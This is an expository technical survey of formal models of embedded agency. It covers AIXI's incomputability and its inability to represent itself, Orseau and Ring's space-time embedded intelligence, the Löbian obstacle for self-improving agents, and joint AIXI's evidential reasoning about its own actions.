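# Competing formal ideals of an agent that is part of its own world

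## AIXI and why it cannot model a world that contains it

Research on artificial intelligence often starts from a model in which an agent acts on an environment, and the environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. AIXI is the best-known mathematical ideal built on this model. It has unlimited computing power, gives some weight to every computable environment and more to simpler ones, and always picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The name joins "AI" to ξ (xi), his symbol for the weighted mixture of environments.

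Nobody can build AIXI, and Hutter offers it as an ideal to approximate. Unlike AIXI, any agent that somebody does build will be part of the world it acts on. Its computations will run in that world, its memory will be stored there, and events there could break it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls agents of this kind embedded and agents like AIXI dualistic. It compares a dualistic agent to a person playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself because he is not in the game.

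### Programs as hypotheses

The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2k, which gives 10 as the next number. It also fits the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which gives 58, but hardly anyone asked to guess the next number answers 58. Shane Legg and Hutter use this example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) to motivate a numerical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. Each hypothesis is treated as a computer program that prints the data, and its complexity is the program's length in bits. A program of length ℓ has weight 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight, and a 20-bit program starts with about a thousandth of the weight of a 10-bit one. This weighting is called the universal prior, and it goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s.

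The same prior has a second description, which Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use as its definition. Take a universal machine U, one that can run any program, and feed it fair coin flips in place of a program. The probability that its output begins with the string x is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where |p| is the length of the program p. The weights depend on which universal machine one picks, a dependence that Hutter calls slight in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* and that later work, some of it his own, found to be larger.

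M is not quite a probability distribution. Some programs print a few symbols and then run on forever in silence, so the probability of seeing x can exceed the summed probabilities of all the ways in which x might continue. Mathematicians call a function with this licence a semimeasure. It assigns at most 1 to the empty string, and to every string x at least as much as it assigns to all one-symbol extensions of x together:

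$$\nu(x) \;\geq\; \sum_{a} \nu(xa)$$

One cannot tidy the gap away by striking out the silent programs, since no algorithm can tell in general which programs will fall silent. (In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying.)

### The decision formula

An agent's data depend partly on what it does. At each step t it takes an action a_t and receives a percept, made up of an observation o_t and a reward r_t. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. *Universal Intelligence* illustrates this with a game. In each round two coins spin, the player guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If they might be biased,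 a better policy uses the history to decide when to switch guesses.

A hypothesis about such a world is a program q that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, without looking ahead to actions the agent has not yet taken. With that, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, can put AIXI on one line. At step k of a life that lasts m steps, the agent takes the action

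$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,[\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of every program q that would output exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to o_mr_m in response to the actions a₁ to a_m. For the steps before k, these are the actions and percepts that occurred, so any program that got a past percept wrong is excluded. AIXI learns only through this elimination. The square bracket holds the reward still to come. To its left, sums that average over the percepts the environment might send alternate with maxima that select the agent's best available action. They alternate in order of time, so that a later action can depend on an earlier percept, and the outermost arg max returns the action to take now. In versions with an unlimited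 future, later rewards are discounted so that the total stays finite.

Legg and Hutter turned this into a score for any agent at all. An agent with policy π has universal intelligence

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here E is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, V is π's expected total reward in the environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very well in one environment, which carries little weight, and fails in nearly all the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action was rewarded after which observation scores higher, and AIXI attains the maximum score.

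AIXI's optimality is weaker than it sounds. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes explicit that no agent earns more on average under the universal prior, but that AIXI does not earn the most in every environment. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference with a game in which a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" at each. Answering yes wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds, but gets the player shot in the thirteenth. An intelligent player learns the pattern, says yes and dies, while a less intelligent player who misses it may live. Demski and Garrabrant add that the optimality result is close to trivial, since AIXI is essentially defined as the agent that maximizes reward under this prior. The definition still sets a clear standard for an agent separate from its environment. It is less clear how that standard applies to an agent that is part of its environment,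 and critics often conflate three separate reasons why.

### Harder to compute than anything it considers

A function is computable if a program can work out its values and stop. It is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate each value from below, with guesses that never decrease and get arbitrarily close, as one can for M. It is limit-computable if a program's successive guesses eventually settle on the right value, even if the user can never tell that they have settled. If a function is not even limit-computable, ordinary programs cannot approximate it. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit-computable to guide anything practical.

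The proof that AIXI is not computable starts by supposing that some program does compute its choices. An environment could then run this program and compare each of the agent's actions with the one AIXI would take. It gives no reward until the two differ, and the maximum reward at every step from then on. Since this environment is computable, AIXI assigns it some positive prior weight w. AIXI never deviates from its own choices, so it receives no reward there, and its expected reward eventually falls below w (on a scale where 1 is the maximum). But the environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least w, and deviating would bring the maximum reward in it. Deviating is therefore worth at least w, which is more than AIXI expects from the action it takes. By definition, AIXI always chooses an action with the highest expected reward, so no program can compute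 its choices.

Some versions of AIXI are further from computable than others. Hutter described AIXI in 2012 as limit-computable. Leike and Hutter later proved this only for agents that choose actions within a small margin ε of the best, because confirming that two actions have exactly the same value is harder than telling which of two unequal values is larger. For exact AIXI with an infinite future, as Hutter first defined it, their upper bound is two levels higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

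The hostile environment would have been a world containing AIXI, and the proof shows that no computable world can contain AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, so they don't include a world that contains AIXI and whose percepts depend on what AIXI would do. Leike and Hutter's formal class is slightly wider than the computable environments, since it admits every lower semicomputable semimeasure. This doesn't solve the problem, because any member of the class that always delivers a next percept is computable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as a mismatch of levels between the agent and its hypothesis class.

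In game theory, the property that AIXI lacks here is called a grain of truth. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the true world, including the agents in it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of how hard this condition is to meet. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. Each thinks the other follows some policy of the form "cooperate until round t, or until I defect, and then defect forever". The best reply to any beliefs over this set of policies is also in the set, so each player's prior covers what the other does, and play settles into an equilibrium. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply falls outside the set, and each player follows a policy to which the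 other gave no weight. Leike and colleagues regard this as the normal case, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the worlds it reasons about, and two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, with Hutter among the co-authors) argues that this limitation matters for any agent that shares its world with other agents. Those agents predict what it will do, so to predict them it has to predict what they expect of it. An agent that leaves itself out of its model of the world has no consistent way to do so.

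Lacking a grain of truth does limited harm to AIXI's predictions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that, even if the world is not computable, AIXI's accumulated prediction loss never exceeds that of a given computable predictor by more than the logarithm of one over that predictor's prior weight. Its beliefs may nonetheless oscillate forever, its probabilities may be miscalibrated, and it may get the causal structure of the world wrong. The known optimality results for its actions all require the true world to be in its hypothesis class, and Demski and Garrabrant say they don't know whether AIXI acts well without that assumption.

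One objection to AIXI is that it explains rational action only for an agent much bigger than its world, while every embedded agent is smaller than its world. This differs from the objection that AIXI is impractical, which a theorist could fairly dismiss.

### Nothing can touch the agent

The usual example of the next failure is a robot that runs AIXI on a computer in its head and considers dropping an anvil on its head. For every program q, the formula calculates what would follow if AIXI took the best action at each step up to step m, including the steps after the anvil lands. Some programs predict high-reward percepts after the impact and others predict low-reward ones, and a history without any such impact may provide little evidence to distinguish them. AIXI may therefore predict no harm from dropping the anvil. None of the programs can represent the actual result, which is that AIXI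 would stop choosing actions.

Wyeth and Hutter state the underlying assumption that AIXI's policy is "fixed and not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". AIXI's memory is also assumed to be safe from interference. Hutter describes it as perfect, and the formula uses past percepts as they occurred, with no term for the chance that somebody has altered the record.

A sensible reward might teach AIXI to avoid the anvil. Hutter imagines AIXI in a humanoid robot whose reward depends partly on its battery level and the condition of its body parts. Such a robot would learn to avoid dents, and might generalize from dents to anvils. That would keep it alive in many cases, and is probably the best one can do for AIXI as it stands. But the robot would avoid the anvil only because it expected poor rewards afterwards, and would still assume that it could go on choosing. It would not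 recognize an edit to its code as a change if the edit left its battery and limbs in perfect order.

AIXI's inability to model a world that contains it has little to do with incomputability. Hutter reports that MC-AIXI-CTW, a computable approximation of AIXI, learned Pacman and a simple form of poker from scratch. It is an ordinary program, so a computable world can contain it without paradox. But like AIXI, it plans only in terms of the actions it sends out and the percepts it receives, and nothing in that scheme represents the computer it runs on. (This is an inference from how the approximation works; none of these authors tests it on the anvil problem.) Conversely, one could put AIXI inside its own hypothesis class and still leave nothing in the world able to affect its code.

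### A history without an address

AIXI also receives its history of percepts, o₁r₁, o₂r₂ and so on, already marked as its own, so the formula does not have to specify which object in the universe received them. A physical description of a universe lists particles and laws without marking any object as the agent. An agent that knew this description completely might still not know which of the things described was itself.

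A program that simulates a whole universe, robot included, can serve as one of AIXI's hypotheses only if it is given a rule for reading percepts off some place in the simulation, such as the robot's camera, and an input through which actions enter from outside. The input is awkward because the simulated physics already determines what the robot does. Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI's environment as having a slot that the agent fits into, and a closed universe has no slot. The reading rule locates the agent, but it is part of the hypothesis program q, so for AIXI it only makes q somewhat longer. If the universe holds two copies of the robot, in different rooms but with identical histories, whether AIXI's next action moves one body or both depends on how each program happens to connect the input. AIXI can weigh the different connections by program length, but it cannot separately represent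 the question of which copy it is.

Demski and Garrabrant pass on Rob Bensinger's suggestion to give the agent three separate things: what it knows of itself by introspection, hypotheses about the universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. They are not sure that this is the right structure, and remark that babies hardly seem to learn this way.

### What could replace AIXI

*Embedded Agency* gives some reason to doubt that these failures can be repaired one at a time. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of an embedded agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. They stress that these features are entangled. For example, an agent can improve itself because it has parts, and a world much larger than the agent may contain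 copies of it, in which case it no longer has a single output channel.

Even the arg max at the front of Hutter's formula is in doubt. An agent may take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. It now wants to compare the options by asking what it can expect if it takes the five. The probability of taking the five is zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability divides zero by zero. A dualist agent never meets this difficulty, because its own action is an input to the world and no fact within it. For an embedded agent the action is one more fact about the world, and Demski and Garrabrant say that it is then unclear what choosing the better action means. (Merely adding some uncertainty does not cure this. An agent that would take the five only if a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits will conclude that taking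 the five goes with being insane.)

The question is then what ideal, if any, replaces AIXI when the agent is part of the world. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's space-time embedded intelligence defines the ideal agent as the starting program that does best in a world that can run and rewrite it. Several variants of AIXI keep most of Hutter's formalism and extend the agent's hypotheses to cover its own actions. Logical induction, by Garrabrant and colleagues, drops the assumption of unlimited computing power and defines good beliefs for a reasoner that has not had time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism describes the universe without a privileged observer, in terms of which computations it runs, including the agent's own. Each proposal must be tested on the same three questions: what an agent should do when the world can rewrite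 or destroy it, what it should believe when the world can alter its memory, and how it should work out which place, moment or copy is its own.

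## Space-time embedded intelligence: choosing the best starting program

Hutter's formula gives an action at every step, on the assumption that something outside the world does each calculation. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposes an ideal with only one choice, which is what bits a designer first writes into a memory block in the world. From then on the world runs those bits, and it may also overwrite or erase them. The ideal agent is the starting string of bits that leads to the best future on average.

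Orseau and Ring start with a measure of intelligence for dualist agents and reach this definition by removing the agent's protections from the world one at a time.

### Limits on time and memory

They begin with Legg's universal intelligence, which they write as a recursion. Let h be the history so far, π(a | h) the probability that the policy π chooses action a, and ξ(o | ha) the probability that the weighted mixture of environments gives to observation o, which includes the reward r. The value of carrying on with π is then

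$$V(\pi,h) = \sum_{a}\pi(a\mid h)\sum_{o}\xi(o\mid ha)\,\big[\,r + V(\pi,hao)\,\big]$$

and the agent's score is its value at the empty history. The measure ignores computing time, and Orseau and Ring remark that an agent designed to maximize it, namely AIXI, would compute forever and never take an action.

Stuart Russell had already proposed a remedy in 1995, five years before Hutter introduced AIXI. His *bounded optimality* starts from a particular machine M and considers only the set Π^M of policies that M can run. At each step the policy gets a fixed slice of real time, say a hundredth of a second. If it has not produced an action by then, the machine takes a default action, and the computation continues in the next slice. The best policy for the machine is

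$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi^M}\sum_{q}p(q)\,u(h(\pi,q))$$

Here p(q) is the probability of environment q, h(π, q) is the history that π and q produce together, and u is the utility of that history. A rough but timely answer can now yield higher utility than a perfect one that arrives too late.

Orseau and Ring combine the two ideas. They allow each policy t̃ computation steps per interaction and l̃ bits of memory, which must hold both its code and anything it remembers. At each interaction, the policy outputs an action and the policy that will replace it at the next interaction. It receives only the latest observation, so it can remember something only by writing it into its successor. The best agent of this kind chooses good actions and good successors within its limits. No program can find this agent in general, but the agent is an ordinary program that a computable world could contain.

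That removes AIXI's incomputability but keeps the agent separate from the world. The environment still receives only the agent's actions, and nothing in it can read or change the agent's code.

### A world that can rewrite the agent

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau grants that the traditional framework is quite safe if one assumes the agent's brain is unbreakable, ageless and immune to drugs, heat and magnetic fields. He doubts that this assumption will hold for software, and he expects future AI systems to face a huge number of attempts to crack or modify them.

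A *space-embedded agent* keeps its code and memory in the world. At step t the current policy π_t proposes a next policy π′. The world reads the proposal and installs the actual next policy π_{t+1}, which may be the same as π′, slightly different, or junk. Actions and observations no longer need channels of their own. The agent acts by writing something into its memory where the world can read it, and it observes whatever the world writes there. The value becomes

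$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{\pi'}\pi_t(\pi')\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h\pi_t\pi')\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h\pi_t\pi'\pi_{t+1})+V(\pi_{t+1},h\pi_t\pi')\big]$$

where h now records the earlier policies, both proposed and installed, ρ gives the probabilities of what the world will install next, and γ_t is the weight of step t.

Such an agent can in principle predict that engineers will fit it with new sensors or more efficient code. According to Orseau and Ring, AIXI cannot make this prediction even in principle. Neither can the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. (Their companion paper studies worlds that can alter an agent's memory but not its code.)

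When worlds can depend on an agent's code, however, no reward-seeking agent does asymptotically as well as every other agent in all worlds. For any agent π, there is a world that checks the agent's code and gives a reward of 0 at every step if the code is π's and 1 at every step otherwise. Such a world can treat two programs differently even if they behave identically, unlike the hostile environment in the proof that AIXI is incomputable, which responds only to actions.

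This result rules out an agent that is best in every world, but not one that is best on average, because a world that punishes π lowers π's score only in proportion to that world's weight. Orseau and Ring define their ideal agent by its average score, so their result does not undermine it.

### A world that also runs the agent

The space-embedded agent still has an unrealistic advantage, because an outside machine with unlimited computing power runs π_t and the world receives only the output. A real agent cannot have more computing power or memory than its world provides, so Orseau and Ring's last step is to have the world perform this computation too.

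In the formula, the term π_t(π′) gives way to the probability that the world, when it runs the current contents of the agent's memory, will produce π′. Both probabilities then describe the world's behaviour, and one can multiply them into a single transition from the memory states so far to the next one. This gives the *space-time-embedded agent*:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1)$$

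$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\,\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\,\big]$$

The starting program π₁ is the string the designer writes, and Π^l̃ is the set of strings of at most l̃ bits. For later steps, π_t is what the agent's part of the world contains at step t, π_{<t} is the sequence of its earlier contents, and Π is the set of all possible contents. The distribution ρ gives the probability of each next state. The utility u lies between 0 and 1, and the weights γ_t sum to 1, so an endless future still has a finite value. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, restate the definition as an expectation, in which π* is the starting program with the highest expected sum of γ_t u(π_{1:t}).

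This formula takes a single maximum, over starting programs, of an average over what the world might do. Hutter's formula instead takes a maximum at every step.

The definition no longer includes the time limit t̃, since the world determines how much computation the agent gets. The length limit l̃ now applies only to the starting program. Without it, the best program might be infinitely long, because nothing is yet known about the environment at the start and a longer program could prepare for more possibilities. Orseau and Ring interpret l̃ as the number of bits that the programmers are ready to use. After the first step, the agent may acquire more memory, spread to other machines or lose half its code. The world's dynamics then determine its size, and a second length limit would override them.

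A game from Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, illustrates what this last step adds. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can crack the box open and take all ten, which requires it to reverse a hash, a very expensive computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Legg and Hutter's measure cannot represent this game, because in their environments only an agent's actions have effects, and its thinking has none. In a space-time-embedded world, thinking is a physical process like any other, and ρ can assign each starting program the heat that it would generate and the prizes that it would get. (Soares does not apply Orseau and Ring's definition to his game; this is an inference from the formula.)

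Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, finds the example weak because a program that approximates AIXI and controls its own computations would learn from experience what makes it heat up. He prefers a version in which the heat damages the hardware, so that the agent takes actions it never chose. AIXI would not learn to predict this, because it plans its own actions rather than predicting them. The change makes no difference to Orseau and Ring's definition, since ρ already covers everything that happens to the agent's bits.

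### The tape and the heart

Orseau and Ring offer two ways to picture this. In one, the world is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, and one of its tapes is the agent's. The machine uses that tape just like its other working tapes, with no special interface and no outside computer. Several agents can each have their own tape.

The other picture is a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. All cells follow the same rule, which determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. The designer fills in a square of √l̃ by √l̃ cells, and the cells around it may start in any state. The square contains a pattern that Orseau and Ring call the agent's heart. The utility is 1 at each step when the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel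 across the grid, may fly in from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives for the most steps in expectation, which may require it to detect gliders and learn to avoid them.

The designer needs the utility function to compare squares, but the winning square need not represent that function or its own heart. It might protect its heart without any code that refers to it. The heart may also drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between agent and environment may blur or vanish soon after they begin to interact. Orseau and Ring therefore treat π_t at later steps as a window on whatever part of the world the utility depends on. The window can cover the entire grid, for instance if the goal is to have as many live cells as possible anywhere. They leave open which part of the computation gives the agent its identity, and what it means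 for the agent to die.

The dualist framework, which separates agent from environment, can sometimes describe an embedded agent correctly. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study agents that run inside worlds like the Game of Life. They prove that if everything that can affect an agent's interior over some number of steps passes through its input cells, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary policy with a memory, and the rest of the grid is equivalent to an environment that the policy only partly observes. A glider that reaches the interior without passing through an input cell breaks this condition.

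### Two programs and two worlds

An invented example shows how the definition compares programs. Suppose the designer thinks only two worlds are possible, a calm one with probability p and a hostile one with probability 1 − p. Only the next 10 steps count, all equally, and the utility is 1 for each step at which the heart is intact. A plain program survives all 10 steps in the calm world but only 2 in the hostile one. A shielded program uses some of its cells for protection and survives 9 steps in either world.

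The plain program's expected survival is 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p steps, and the shielded program's is 9. The plain program is therefore the better choice only if p is above 7/8. At p = 0.8, the calm world is four times as likely as the hostile one, and the plain program survives longer in the calm world. The designer should still install the shielded program, because its expected survival is 9 steps, compared with 8.4 for the plain program.

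A third program, the watchful program, starts without a shield and builds one when it detects the first glider. If it survives 10 steps in the calm world and 8 in the hostile one, its expected survival is 8 + 2p steps. This beats the plain program unless the calm world is certain, and it beats the shielded program if p is above 1/2. But code for detecting gliders takes up space, and if the watchful program is longer than l̃ bits, the designer must choose between the other two. Learning enters the definition only indirectly, as something that some programs do and that raises their scores in worlds where it helps.

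Conditioning the distribution ρ on the states so far is a kind of learning. If the plain program's heart is still intact at the third step, the hostile world is no longer possible, and the conditioned ρ gives the calm world probability 1. But this update happens in the designer's calculation. The plain program has no code to draw this conclusion and could do nothing with it.

### A ranking for designers

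The definition thus ranks the programs a designer could place in the world, but it does not give a program inside the world a method for forming beliefs or making decisions. Orseau and Ring accept something close to this when they write that genuine choice belongs only to the processes, such as programmers, that determine the starting program before it interacts with the world.

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, part of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, objects mainly that the definition measures an agent's intelligence from the standpoint of a superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. Embedded agents cannot step outside the universe to work out how to think. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of rational belief for embedded agents, with foundations as strong as those Bayesian probability theory gives dualist agents.

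The formula relies heavily on the designer's outside standpoint. An arg max requires a function from options to scores, and Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent lacks one. The designer has such a function because she can enter any starting program, including one she will never install, and ρ returns a distribution over what would follow. She treats π₁ as a free input to the world, so no division by zero arises.

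But programmers are part of the world too, as Orseau and Ring point out, and the agent is ultimately a product of the world's initial conditions. A designer who took this into account would need to know what would follow if she installed a program that, given those conditions, she is certain not to install. This is the same difficulty as in the example of the five- and ten-dollar notes. Space-time embedded intelligence still improves on AIXI, which stands outside its world at every step, but it remains dualist because the designer stands outside the world once, when she chooses the program.

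### Is self-reference avoided?

An embedded agent that calculates the consequences of its actions changes the world by calculating, so a complete calculation would have to include itself. Orseau and Ring claim that their framework "circumvents this issue entirely". In it, the designer computes the value of every program, given the resources the world would allow that program, and picks the best one. That program reasons about itself to whatever extent is optimal in its world, which may be not at all.

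This is right for the designer, but Fallenstein and Soares point out that a self-improving program faces the same problem when it chooses its next version. AIXI's definition assumes that its future selves will maximize expected utility, whereas a program that treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the world has to establish that they will behave well.

Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent with a safe default action and a clever adviser that it does not fully trust. The agent follows the adviser's suggestion only if the adviser proves that it is at least as good as the default. If the adviser suggests a successor built on the same plan, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves about its own actions is true. If both use the same proof system, that system would have to prove its own reliability, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this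 strength cannot prove even its own consistency. The agent therefore cannot justify even an obviously harmless rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by Martin Löb.

Simply adding an axiom of trust makes the proof system inconsistent. It also justifies bad decisions. For example, consider an agent whose only goal is for somebody to press a certain button at some time. The agent reasons that if it does not press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

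Orseau and Ring's definition evaluates this agent correctly. If utility depends on the button, a program that waits forever scores 0, and a designer would prefer almost any program that presses it. But the waiting program cannot use the designer's ranking. Orseau and Ring avoid self-reference when evaluating agents, but it returns for any agent that has to do part of the evaluation itself.

### How much the definition assumes

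Wyeth and Hutter grant that Orseau and Ring's final model, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape, seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness. But they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions.

The heart example supports them, since an inert block of cells would be an optimal agent in a world without gliders. AIXI's definition already implies that it predicts by eliminating hypotheses and explores when information is worth the reward given up to get it, but nothing comparable follows about π* until someone specifies ρ and u.

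Orseau had answered similar criticisms in the interview. One was that a block of bits is too general to count as an agent. He replied that the traditional framework also counts a stone as an agent that ignores its inputs and always gives the same output. He added that a real AI system might copy itself and spread over many computers and robots, which would make it hard to identify as a single thing with inputs and outputs. He said "don't blame the framework, blame the real world" to those who found the framework too difficult to work with.

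He is right that the older framework is no stricter about what it admits. But Wyeth and Hutter doubt what one can derive, and he concedes a good deal on that point. Wyeth remarks elsewhere that a complete theory of bounded rationality would have to be something like an optimal program for one's physical machine, and that even an approximate solution would seem to solve AI in practice. Orseau and Ring's π* is such a program. They say that their equation "precisely represents the goal" of people trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it is hard to fault as a statement of that goal. They also admit that it may be a step back from Russell for narrower tasks, because it hides the action-observation loop and makes it harder to reason about what the agent does.

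"Space-time embedded intelligence" proposes that ρ is best taken as a universal semimeasure, biased by all the knowledge that the programmers have or consider relevant. Yet its conclusion admits that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", meaning the universe in which we live. One of the few things it can say about ρ is that it allows intelligent patterns to last over large spans of space and time, partly because of skulls. In the example of the two worlds, the answer depended on whether p was above 7/8, and the definition does not help determine p.

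Soares concludes that the definition does little to explain how an agent should learn about the world that computes it, because the designer has to supply a ρ that already describes her beliefs about that world. Lewandowski and colleagues similarly observe that this line of work did not address learning with limited capacity.

Soares describes why one obvious way of building a reduced copy of ρ into the program does not solve this. The program considers only worlds that run for at most t computation steps between one observation and the next. To consider all of them, it must itself run for more than t steps in that time. The world that runs the program must then also run for more than t steps, so the program gives that world a probability of zero.

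## Joint AIXI and Self-AIXI: agents that predict their own actions

Orseau and Ring gave up most of Hutter's formalism. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI keeps it and changes only how the agent treats its own actions. AIXI's hypotheses take the actions as input and predict only the percepts, so a hypothesis gains no weight by explaining why the agent acts as it does. Joint AIXI's hypotheses predict both actions and percepts, as a physical theory of a world with an agent in it would have to.

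This is the most obvious way to put AIXI into its own world, and researchers usually assumed that it fails. Wyeth and Hutter found no solid proof of that, so they tried to prove it. Their results were mixed.

### Actions as evidence

Joint AIXI applies the universal prior M to the string a₁e₁a₂e₂…, where a_t is the action at step t and e_t is the percept. Write M as a sum of hypotheses ν_i with prior weights w_i, and let h be the history so far. The probability of the next percept after the action a_t is then

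$$M(e_t\mid h a_t)=\sum_i w_i(h a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid h a_t),\qquad w_i(h a_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h a_t)}{M(h a_t)}$$

In AIXI, only the percepts change these weights. In joint AIXI, the factor ν_i(h a_t) includes the probability the hypothesis assigned to the agent's actions, even the one the agent is still considering, so each available action has its own set of weights. Joint AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected reward according to these probabilities.

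Suppose an agent has two buttons, A and B, that are connected to nothing. It gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the generous hypothesis, the agent presses A with probability 0.9, and a reward arrives with probability 0.9 whichever button it presses. Under the stingy hypothesis, both probabilities are 0.1.

If the agent presses A, the weight of the generous hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because it gave A nine times the probability that the other hypothesis did. The probability of a reward is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent presses B, the weights are reversed and the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A mixture that learns only from percepts gives 0.5 in both cases. Joint AIXI therefore presses A, even though the buttons do nothing under either hypothesis.

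Philosophers call this decision rule evidential decision theory. An agent that follows it chooses the action that would be the best news about the world, while an agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what the action would cause. Wyeth and Hutter say that joint AIXI's beliefs encode a form of evidential decision theory.

It is sometimes sensible for an agent to learn from its own actions. If another agent runs the same source code, the first agent's choice is good evidence of what the other will do. Wyeth expects such learning to affect how an agent plays against copies of itself, though he has not worked out how.

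With the two buttons, it goes badly wrong. Suppose the stingy hypothesis is right about the rewards, and the agent presses A ten times and receives one reward. Each press of A multiplies the odds in favour of the generous hypothesis by 9, and each missing reward divides them by 9, so an unrewarded press leaves the odds unchanged. The one rewarded press multiplies them by 81, so the agent now considers the generous hypothesis 81 times as likely as the stingy one. A mixture that learned only from percepts would favour the stingy hypothesis by about 43 million to one.

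The agent errs because neither hypothesis describes an agent that always presses A and is rarely rewarded. The universal prior includes a hypothesis that does, and it would soon outweigh the other two. The error can last only if no hypothesis can predict the agent's actions together with its percepts, and joint AIXI may well produce such actions. Like AIXI, it chooses by a maximization that can be harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, instead of drawing its actions from its own beliefs.

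### Learning a world that copies the action

Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions as if an adversary had picked them, and ask what joint AIXI's prior can still learn about the percepts. In their very simple test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step, observes nothing, and receives a reward equal to its choice.

Although a person would notice the pattern within a few rounds, there is an infinite sequence of actions for which M infinitely often gives the copied reward a probability clearly below 1, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of rewards shrinks to zero. AIXI's own mixture cannot fail in this way because one of its hypotheses is the copying environment, which predicts every reward correctly. The probability that the mixture assigns to the rewards therefore never falls below that hypothesis's prior weight. Wyeth and Hutter prove the result about M by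 adapting a theorem from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, a 2011 paper by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane.

Joint AIXI's prior also contains the copying environment, paired with every computable way of choosing actions. But those pairs only guarantee a minimum probability for the whole history, and that probability is the product of the actions' probability and the percepts' probability. M can therefore meet the minimum by predicting the actions well, even if it predicts the percepts badly. This is how the generous hypothesis won in the two-button example.

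The failure also depends on M being a semimeasure, which means that its probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than 1. The usual remedy, Solomonoff normalization, divides each probability by their sum. For example, if M assigns probability 0.6 to the copied reward and 0.006 to the other reward, normalization raises the probability of the copied reward to about 0.99.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this correction, joint AIXI's prior learns every deterministic environment, provided that the history never ends. The probability it assigns to the correct next percept approaches 1 whatever actions the agent takes, even in the copying environment with the sequence of actions on which the uncorrected prior fails.

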